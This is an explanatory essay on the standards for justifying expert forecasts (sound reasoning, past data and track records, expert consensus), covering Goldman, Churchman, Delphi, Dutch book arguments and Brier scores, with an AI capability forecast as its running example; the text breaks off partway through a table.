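# What justifies an expert forecast: argument, data and expert agreement

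## What it means for a forecast to be justified

An expert forecast is a claim about the future from someone with special knowledge of the subject. An economist might forecast next year's inflation, an epidemiologist the course of an outbreak, and a computer scientist what AI systems will be able to do. Ministers, investors and patients act on such forecasts before anyone can check them, so they need a way to tell well-supported forecasts from poorly supported ones.

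There are three standards for whether a forecast is justified, each based on a different kind of support. On the rational standard, a forecast is justified if it follows by sound reasoning from principles or a model one has reason to accept. On the data-based standard, it is justified if the outcomes of similar past events or the forecaster's own track record support it. On the consensus standard, it is justified if suitably qualified experts agree on it.

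Someone might forecast that by the end of 2028 an AI system will complete, unaided, about half of the software projects it attempts that would take a skilled programmer a month of working time. Researchers call the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate its time horizon, so this forecast is that the 50% time horizon for software projects will reach a month by that date. The success rate is separate from the forecaster's confidence. One person might think it 80% likely that some system will reach the 50% rate by then, and another only 5%.

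### A justified forecast, a true one and a trusted one

Suppose a researcher makes this forecast today, using good evidence and careful reasoning. A war then cuts off the supply of chips, and no such system exists by the forecast date. Her forecast was false but justified, because justification depends on the reasons and evidence she had at the time, and she had no reason to expect the war. If someone else picks 2028 at random and the system arrives that year, his forecast is correct but unjustified. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about how good a forecast was. A long series of outcomes is much better evidence, which is why track records matter to the data-based standard.

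Whether a forecaster is justified in her forecast is a separate question from whether a listener is justified in relying on it. A researcher may have excellent reasons, but a minister who cannot follow them is not justified in relying on her unless he has some other ground for doing so. Conversely, a minister can quite reasonably trust a forecaster with a superb record on the one occasion when she has been careless. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on which experts to trust, distinguishes the expert's reasons for her conclusion, R, from the reasons a listener may have for believing that her reasons are good, R*. The listener usually lacks R but may have R*. Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

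### The novice and two rival experts

Goldman's test case is a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a question in their field. The novice has no opinions about the field, or none that he trusts enough to use, so he cannot judge the experts as another specialist would, by starting from her own views of the subject. He also cannot follow a general rule of believing what people tell him, because he would have to believe both experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can still use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

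Arguments belong to the rational standard, though the novice can rarely apply it directly. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people inside the field can tell whether they are true. The novice is no better placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But he can sometimes observe how experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves the best objections unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more. Goldman treats this as indirect and fallible support, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is.

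The agreement of other experts is the consensus standard itself, and here Goldman does some mathematics. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that a first and a second expert believe it. On learning both facts, the novice should multiply his odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose the first expert believes such claims in 80% of the cases where they are true and 40% of the cases where they are false. The first fraction is then 2, and a novice who began at even odds moves to two to one, or 67%. Suppose the second expert is equally good and independent of the first, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one expert's opinion does not help predict the other's. The second fraction is then also 2, and the novice reaches 80%. If the second expert instead follows the first,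 the second fraction is 1 and the novice stays at 67%. His agreement adds nothing even if he follows the first only 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true.

Goldman also counts credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Established members of a field certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods and accepted the propositions they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that other specialists found its holder competent by their own standards. It provides little evidence of whether she is good at predicting when events will happen.

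Interests and biases are reasons to discount other support for a forecast. They never support a forecast themselves, so they fit none of the three standards. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A novice can often find out who pays an expert, but a bias that runs through a whole field is harder to see. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually overstates its findings to protect its funding. In that case, agreement from more members of the field supports a forecast less than it appears to.

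Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source, fall under the data-based standard. Goldman argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers without knowing the field, because a statement may be esoteric when the expert makes it but easy for anyone to check later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If the expert is repeatedly right on questions with too many possible answers for luck to explain it, the novice can conclude that she knows something he does not, without learning what it is. Forecasts suit this method better than almost any other kind of expert claim because they come with a date. But Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally be able to get the records of the particular experts he is judging.

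Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the list can do what Goldman wants. He agrees that these are the right things to look at and that people do look at them, but he argues that using them well takes the expertise the novice lacks. A novice can use them to extend trust from sources he already relies on to new ones, but not to tell whether he was right to rely on the old ones. On climate change, Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine scientists unless the scientists are also skilled debaters. Independence is just as hard to judge, because scientists constantly and properly depend on one another (a biologist takes evolutionary theory largely on trust), and telling healthy dependence from herding requires detailed knowledge of the field. Levy seems right about arguments and agreement, but his objection has less force against a record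 of dated, clearly worded forecasts. An outsider can score these once the dates have passed, although someone still has to decide which old forecasts resemble the new one closely enough to count.

### Where the three standards come from

Goldman's list is about whom to believe, but an older body of work in systems theory is about the claim itself and what could guarantee it. C. West Churchman, an American philosopher, asked how one would design science if starting again from nothing. He called any arrangement for producing knowledge an inquiring system. Churchman (1962), in *On Inquiring Systems*, divides such a system into twelve parts, from the supply of staff and facilities to the use of stored results, and asks which are separable. A part is separable if it can be optimized without regard to the state of the others. Two men digging a trench are separable because each man's work adds to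 the total, but a factory's purchasing department is not, because the best purchasing policy depends on the production schedule.

Churchman used this idea to restate the old quarrel between rationalists and empiricists. Rationalists hold that one can perfect the part of inquiry that derives a model's consequences without attending to the rest, and empiricists hold the same about the part that collects data. In a 1971 book he developed the quarrel into five designs for inquiry, each named after a philosopher. *Churchman's Inquiring Systems* (Linden, Kuhn and colleagues, 2007) summarises the book, and in its foreword Richard Mason sorts the designs by what comes first. A Leibnizian system starts from axioms and deduces consequences from them, and observations matter only so far as they fit the scheme. A Lockean system generalises from observations, so laws matter only so far as they help to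 explain the data. The Kantian, Hegelian and Singerian systems combine or oppose these two.

Mitroff and Turoff applied the scheme to forecasting in a 1975 chapter on the philosophical foundations of Delphi, a method in which anonymous experts answer a survey, see the group's answers and revise their own. They describe each system by the questions its analysts would ask about any claim. The Leibnizian analyst wants a purely rational justification, independent of empirical or personal considerations. She asks whether one can build a model that underlies the claim, how its author deduced the result, and whether the result is precise and certain. The Lockean analyst holds that data come before theory. He asks how one could justify the claim without any formal model, using "objective data or the consensus of some group of expert judges". He also wants the supporting statistics and the probability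 that the claim is right.

The two schools also differ in what they accept as a guarantee. Leibnizians require a strict specification of what counts as a proof, and a system that is consistent and complete. Mitroff and Turoff point out that these guarantees also depend on the model-builder's faith that she has understood the situation. Lockeans rely on agreement, and treat a generalisation as factual if enough experts accept it.

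Mitroff and Turoff illustrate how the two schools fail to address each other's arguments with the criticism of a computer model of the world economy, population and resources that Jay Forrester and Dennis Meadows built in the early 1970s. They describe the model as almost purely Leibnizian and in effect independent of data. Some critics judged it on those terms, asking whether its internal theory agreed with current economics. More of them complained that a sound forecast needed accurate statistics. Mitroff and Turoff doubted that either approach could be correct without the other.

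"Rational standard" is a plainer name for the Leibnizian demand. The Lockean demand can be met by either data or expert consensus, and separating these two options gives the data-based and consensus standards.

The split comes from what agreement originally did for an empiricist. Churchman describes one way to make an observation objective, which is to take a class of observers of the same thing and keep only what their responses have in common. He adds that the quality of the class matters, but not its size. If twenty competent people read a thermometer and all report 31 degrees, their agreement is good evidence because each of them looked. Data and consensus are much the same thing in this case, so treating them as one does little harm. But nobody has observed the end of 2028. Churchman notes that for Locke's observer, who can record sensations but has no objective way to go beyond them,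 the future "must be largely a mystery". A Delphi survey addresses this by treating the experts' opinions as the raw data and their degree of consensus as the test of validity, which is why Mitroff and Turoff think it would be hard to find a purer Lockean procedure. Linstone and Turoff, in their introduction to the same part of the book, likewise call the foundation that Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher had earlier given the method "largely of a Lockean nature". The experts in such a survey agree on a judgement, which may rest on a great deal of data or on hardly any.

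Data and expert agreement can conflict. A panel may settle on a date that the past record does not support. Mitroff and Turoff warn that the opinions that survive a Delphi may be a compromise rather than the best ones, and that where relying on expert judgement about the future seems too risky, agreement among the experts does not remove the risk. A majority can also disagree with a few people who have better records. Goldman writes that if scientific creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to switch sides, because the reliability of each group and the independence of its members matter more than its size. A standard that accepted "data or consensus" could not settle such conflicts, since both sides would meet it.

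### Putting numbers on forecasts

A prediction that something will happen is hard to judge fairly unless we know how sure the forecaster was. A probability forecast expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. These numbers can go wrong in two different ways.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. Someone who gives a month-long time horizon a 70% chance by the end of 2027 but only 60% by the end of 2028 is incoherent, since a system that arrives by the earlier date has also arrived by the later one. Anyone can detect this without waiting for an outcome, so coherence is a natural minimum for the rational standard. It isn't sufficient, because a coherent forecaster can still be wrong about nearly everything.

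Correspondence is the fit between forecasts and what in fact happened, and it is what the data-based standard looks for in a forecaster's record. One aspect of it is calibration: events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. (Philosophers of science sometimes use the same word for a specialist's rating of her peers, which is a different matter.) The usual overall measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared difference between the probability given, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

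$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose five of ten events happen. The first forecaster says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, and each forecast has a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25, so her average score is 0.25. The second says 80% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. He is also perfectly calibrated. Eight of his forecasts have a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 and two have a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.60 and an average score of 0.16. He does better because he gave different probabilities to events that turned out differently, a quality forecasters call resolution.

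The score of a single forecast provides very little evidence of whether the forecast was justified. A person who gives the month-long project a 70% chance will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, and neither score shows whether 70% was the right probability to give in 2026.

### What the 2028 forecast would have to meet

Before applying any standard, one would have to specify which kinds of software project count, how much initial instruction "unaided" allows, and who decides whether the result is good enough. Experts who appear to disagree about the date may have different projects in mind.

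Someone applying the rational standard would then ask for a model of what determines the length of task an AI system can complete, a reason to accept each of its assumptions for the years up to 2028, and a demonstration that, under those assumptions, task length reaches a month by then. She would also ask how far the date moves when an assumption changes slightly, since even a valid derivation can leave the date uncertain by a decade.

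Under the data-based standard, a forecaster has to support the forecast with outcomes. These might be measurements of how the time horizon has grown so far, along with some reason to think that growth on test tasks carries over to real projects. They might come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to estimate a frequency from, such as earlier attempts to extrapolate a technical trend about as far. They could also be the forecaster's own earlier predictions about AI, scored against what happened.

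The consensus standard requires deciding who is qualified to judge the forecast. The candidates are researchers who build AI systems, engineers who manage month-long software projects, and forecasters with good records on other subjects. The standard also requires knowing how many of them accept the forecast, what probability they assign to it, and how they reached their answers. If most of them had taken the date 2028 from the same published trend line, their agreement would add little evidence beyond the trend line itself.

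## The rational standard: deriving a forecast from principles and models

Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even though that asteroid has never hit anything. They start from a theory of gravity and measure the asteroid's position and speed. They then decide which other bodies pull on it strongly enough to matter, and calculate its path. Since no measurement is exact, they get a range of possible paths, and the chance of an impact depends on how much of that range meets the Earth.

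The rational standard is at its strongest when a forecast of an asteroid's path is derived from the laws of gravity. The derivation can show whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth, because those laws apply to every asteroid. A count of past impacts shows only roughly how often asteroids of a given size hit. A derivation can also support a forecast of something that has never happened, as long as its principles apply to the new case.

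A derivation also helps people find where they disagree. If one astronomer puts the chance of impact at 1% and another at 3%, they can compare their work line by line. Perhaps one of them used older observations or ignored the pull of Jupiter. Once they find the difference, they often know what measurement would settle it.

Finally, anyone with the training can repeat the calculation from the same measurements, whether or not the first astronomer is honest, famous or usually right. Goldman's novice could test the forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 only by waiting for it, but a second astronomer can check the calculation now. A minister who cannot follow the mathematics can still ask a rival specialist to look for mistakes, which would be hard if the forecast were a hunch.

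### Prediction as deduction from laws

The classic account of such derivations comes from two philosophers of science, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. Their subject was what it takes to explain an event. They held that an explanation has two kinds of premise: statements of particular conditions, C, and general laws, L. From these one deduces a description of the event, E:

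$$C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k,\; L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r \;\Rightarrow\; E$$

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises quickly. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand when heated, and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so its level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

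Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a sound explanation of an event E. A description of E must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. They argued that the same requirements apply to predictions, which differ from explanations only in what we know at the time. We explain E if we know it has happened and then find the laws and conditions it follows from, and we predict it if we derive it from them before it happens.

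Hempel and Oppenheim hold that a complete explanation could have served as a prediction. They apply this test to the statement that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Many cars with burst tyres stay upright, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. The explanation is therefore incomplete without further laws and conditions.

Requiring the premises to be true is too strict for forecasts. Hempel and Oppenheim considered the weaker requirement that the evidence strongly support the premises, but rejected it because an explanation could then stop being correct when the evidence changed. That worry is sensible for explanations, but a justified forecast can turn out false, so the rational standard can only require premises that the forecaster has good reason to accept at the time. Her reasons for accepting a law usually include past observations,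 so even a perfect derivation is subject to the problem of induction, the question of why the past should be any guide to the future.

Many useful laws are statistical. If 95% of patients with an infection recover on a certain drug, a doctor can expect the next patient to recover, but she can't deduce it. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, therefore distinguished inductive explanation and prediction from the deductive kind. By then philosophers were calling the deductive account the covering-law model, because a general law "covers" the particular event.

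Human affairs fit the model less well. In the autumn of 1946 cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a large speculator, who had begun to sell because he feared he held too much, and smaller speculators, who had panicked and followed him. Hempel and Oppenheim saw this as the outline of a covering-law explanation. The unstated laws were the law of supply and demand and some regularities in how people protect their money. They admitted that nobody could yet formulate those laws precisely. A trader who had known all this the day before could hardly have derived how far the price would fall.

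### Forecasting where there are no strict laws

Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought that forecasters in the inexact sciences should stop trying to imitate astronomers. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), they accepted that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences but denied this for the inexact ones. They did not use "inexact" as an insult, and in the RAND edition of 1960 they applied it to engineering and medicine as well as most of the social sciences.

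Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, reduce Helmer's position to four theses. Forecasters can treat the quasi-laws of the social sciences the way physicists treat natural laws. A prediction does not need a strict logical derivation. The conditions for a good explanation differ from those for a good prediction. And any forecasting method has to draw on experts' local knowledge and on their tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words.

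A quasi-law is a generalisation with exceptions that nobody can list completely. The philosopher Lange (2002) gives an example from the eighteenth-century British navy. Only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or someone had committed fraud, or he had been especially gallant as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Lange argues that the claim is meaningful despite its vague ending, because we can easily imagine what would refute it and what would explain away an apparent exception.

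The naval example also helps to show that we can explain some events we could not have predicted. If a historian finds a butcher's son among the officers, he can look for an aristocratic patron, and if he finds one he has explained the commission. A forecaster could not have known which butchers' sons would find patrons. She could reasonably have forecast, though, that most of the next hundred officers would be aristocrats, although no strict law entailed it. Evidence can also support a prediction without explaining the outcome, as when a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm.

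Aligica (2003), in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies*, argues that predictive arguments are evidential, meaning that their premises support the conclusion without proving it. Much of that support comes from unwritten background knowledge. An experienced physician may see that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say which signs she relied on. Helmer and Rescher proposed that forecasters use such judgement systematically. They also recommended simulation and operational gaming, in which people act out the parts in a conflict, as substitutes for experiments that can't be done.

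They seem right about how people manage to predict things in inexact fields. But once expert judgement replaces the law, most of the advantages of a derivation disappear. The physician's colleague can't inspect her premises or find the step at which he disagrees. To rely on her forecast, he needs a premise about her, such as that her judgements of this kind are usually correct, and only her track record can support that. Simulation keeps more of the advantages, because its builders have to write down their assumptions, which others can then criticise.

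### Coherence as a minimum

A forecaster's probabilities must obey the axioms of probability, whether she uses strict laws, quasi-laws or her own judgement. No probability can be below 0, a certain event has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of an event and its negation must therefore add up to 1.

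Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to the claim that an AI system will meet the month-long 2028 forecast and 0.5 to the claim that none will. If these numbers express her confidence, she should think 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the forecast comes true, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it does not. If an opponent sells her both bets at these prices, she pays $1.10 and gets back only $1, because exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her probabilities had added up to only 0.9, the opponent would have bought both bets from her for 90 cents and made a certain profit of 10 cents. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) also uses 0.6 and 0.5, with rain as the example.

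A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and the argument based on it goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Conversely, if the prices obey the axioms, no such set exists, given some restrictions on which bets count.

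The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because the forecaster can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever opponent. An opponent who bought both bets from her at her prices would give her a certain profit of 10 cents, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". A better interpretation, close to what Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind, is that the bets reveal an inconsistency, since she has valued them at $1.10 when together they are worth exactly one dollar.

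A second argument for coherence leaves money out and looks at accuracy. It uses squared error, the quantity that the Brier score averages. Compare the forecaster's pair of numbers with the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45:

| Probability of event, of its negation | Total squared error if the event happens | Total squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.50 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
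| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is better by 0.005 in both cases, so the forecaster can see, without knowing what will happen, that she should abandon her numbers. If we plot each pair of probabilities as a point, the two possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general result for squared error and a family of similar measures. For every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that does better in every possible outcome, and no set does better than a coherent one in every possible outcome.

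Even so, the theorem doesn't determine how a forecaster should repair her numbers. The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. She correctly gives heads 0.7, but gives tails 0.6. Every pair of numbers that is certain to have a lower squared error than hers gives heads something other than 0.7. The obvious repair is 0.7 and 0.3, but if the coin lands tails, this pair has an error of 0.98, compared with 0.65 for her original pair. She should still make that repair because of what she knows about the coin, not because of coherence alone, since 0.55 and 0.45 are just as coherent.

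The two arguments also do not protect a coherent forecaster from being wrong about everything. Someone who gives probability 0 to the Sun rising tomorrow and probability 1 to its not rising obeys all the axioms and is not open to a Dutch book, but she will get the worst possible Brier score when it rises.

In practice, coherence is still a useful, if limited, sign of accuracy. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. In some forecasting studies, however, researchers gave more weight to the forecasts of people who had done well on a set of coherence problems, which made the group's average more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. Mellers and colleagues also gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, selected for their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.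 The superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on the tests of coherence. They also scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster, so the result does not show that making someone more coherent would make her more accurate.

### How doubt adds up over many premises

Coherence also limits how much confidence a long argument can support. Consider a valid argument with ten premises, each 95% likely to be true. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one of them is false cannot exceed the sum of those chances. So the chance that all ten are true is at least

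$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

A valid argument with ten premises, each 95% likely to be true, guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 50% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, that chance is 95%.

The worst case can occur in a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 95% chance of losing. Suppose the ten premises are that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 10. All ten are true only if the winner is among the other ten tickets, which is 50% likely. If the premises covered all twenty tickets, they could not all be true, although each would still be 95% likely.

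A forecaster who adds steps to her argument may therefore make it more convincing but less reliable. When the steps depend on each other, she should estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true, and multiply those probabilities. The product is the probability that every step is true. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because it could be true even if a step is false. If ten independent premises have a 60% chance of all being true, the probability of the conclusion is 60% plus the chance that it is true and at least one premise is false. Critics who multiply a long list of premises to get a tiny probability often leave out this second part.

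### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, a philosopher, and his two co-authors apply the same reasoning to whole arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the fact that the argument is sound. The probability one needs for a decision is

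$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011$$

The risk is about eleven in a million, eleven times the model's estimate, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed. Improving the model's inputs would hardly change this. To reduce the figure, one would have to find out whether the model is sound or what would happen if it isn't.

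An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, so his theory was inadequate. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

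Such mistakes are common enough to matter. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of all papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The share with serious flaws is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, although most came from rounding and copying and may not have affected the conclusions.

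The main test case of Ord and colleagues is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis of an American collider used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis was meant to establish. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe anything if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

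Some physicists give even smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should handle such dangers, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that his argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would still be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can justifiably be confident enough in an argument about new physics for a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ to be useful in a decision.

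The correction is difficult to apply because it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example above, this risk was one in a thousand. If it were one in 100,000, the total would hardly differ from the model's one in a million. If it were one in ten, the total would be about one in a thousand. The model can't supply this number, and Ord and colleagues concede that in the collider case we have very little idea what it should be. Critics have complained that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that it is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This seems right, but it means that the correction depends on judgements of plausibility that the formula doesn't provide.

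The correction can also lower a forecast. Ord and colleagues consider it unimportant for moderate probabilities, but they have in mind arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. Forecasts about economies or new technologies often rest on models that are much more likely to be flawed. For example, a model might give an event an 80% chance. If the model has a 25% chance of being inadequate, and the event has a 20% chance in that case, the corrected probability is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

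The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider roughly follows this approach. Its first argument is that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that ordinary matter stopped. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The three arguments share some physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would overstate their combined strength, but a single mistake is much less likely to defeat all three than to defeat one.

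Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real, and that forecasters test a model's predictions on smaller, more frequent events of the same kind. Testing predictions this way requires data on past outcomes as well as reasoning. Estimating the chance that the argument is flawed also requires such data, because the most direct method is to count how often similar arguments have failed.

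## The data-based standard: past outcomes and track records

A life insurer can forecast how many of its customers will die next year without knowing why any of them will. If 2 in every 1,000 people of a certain age died in each recent year, the insurer can expect about 200 deaths among 100,000 customers of that age. The forecast rests on data about past outcomes, in this case how often people in that reference class died.

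Under the data-based standard, a forecaster's track record can also justify a forecast. If a doctor has been far more accurate than her colleagues at predicting which patients will survive the year, that is a reason to believe her about the next patient, even if she can't explain how she does it.

### Frequencies and trends

The best argument for using frequencies is that they require no theory of what causes the outcome. Political scientists who disagree about why governments fall can still agree on how many fell in the last fifty years. A frequency also includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified. If there had been enough earlier bombs, a record of how far they exceeded their predicted yields would have included the effects of oversights like the one about lithium in the Castle Bravo test.

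Extrapolating a trend is just as simple. If a town has grown by 1,000 people a year for a decade, the obvious forecast is another 1,000 next year. The forecaster doesn't need to know why people are moving there, but she assumes they will keep coming.

It takes some care to turn a yearly frequency into a longer forecast. If an event has a probability f each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

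$$1-(1-f)^T$$

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding up the yearly chances would give 100% and averaging them would give 1%, both of which are wrong. The 63.4% figure depends on the assumption that the yearly chance stays the same.

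### Checking an expert without sharing her knowledge

A track record lets an outsider judge an expert whose reasoning he cannot follow, as in Goldman's example of the eclipse over Santa Fe. He can judge repairs the same way, but sooner. A car owner may not know what is wrong with his engine, but he can tell whether the car starts after the mechanic replaces a part.

Luck is a better explanation for a good record when the questions are easy to guess. A person who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. If 1,000 pundits guess, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, and we are likely to hear about that one. In Goldman's example, the question is which of tens of thousands of drugs will cure a patient. This is much harder to guess, so even a few correct answers are hard to attribute to chance.

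Goldman also thinks a few good records can support trust in many more people. If experts with proven records train students or vouch for colleagues, a novice can infer that these students and colleagues probably have similar knowledge. The inference weakens at each step, because a good forecaster may be a poor teacher.

Track records are useful only if the forecasts are clear enough to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability of anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the context. A forecaster who used such words can also say afterwards that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Numbers and deadlines remove most of these excuses, but the question itself must also be precise. One test is whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues admit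 that some of their own questions failed this test, because people could argue about what makes a country a formally declared nuclear power.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is only useful if forecasters do best by reporting what they really think. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. She expects to be scored (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected Brier score is

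$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what she reports, and (p − q)² is zero if she reports her true belief and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, she gets her best expected score by reporting her true belief. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 50% or 90% gives her 0.25.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose we scored her by the distance between her probability and the outcome instead of the square of that distance. With a belief of 70%, she would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Lower scores are better, so this rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating.

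The derivation assumes that the forecaster wants a good average score. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, a forecaster may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities. The pursuit of media attention can create a similar incentive. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that an expert who wants it should be strident and claim to know more than he does.

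### The three parts of a Brier score

An average Brier score mixes several things that are worth separating. Group a forecaster's N forecasts by the probability she gave. Let group k contain n_k forecasts with probability f_k, and let o_k be the fraction of those events that happened. If ō is the fraction of all the events that happened, then

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

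The three terms are, in order, calibration error, resolution (which lowers the score) and uncertainty (which depends only on the events).

In the earlier example, five of ten events happen. One forecaster always says 50%, and another correctly says 80% for half the events and 20% for the rest. The table adds two people who sort the events as well as the second forecaster but are too confident.

| Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
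|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
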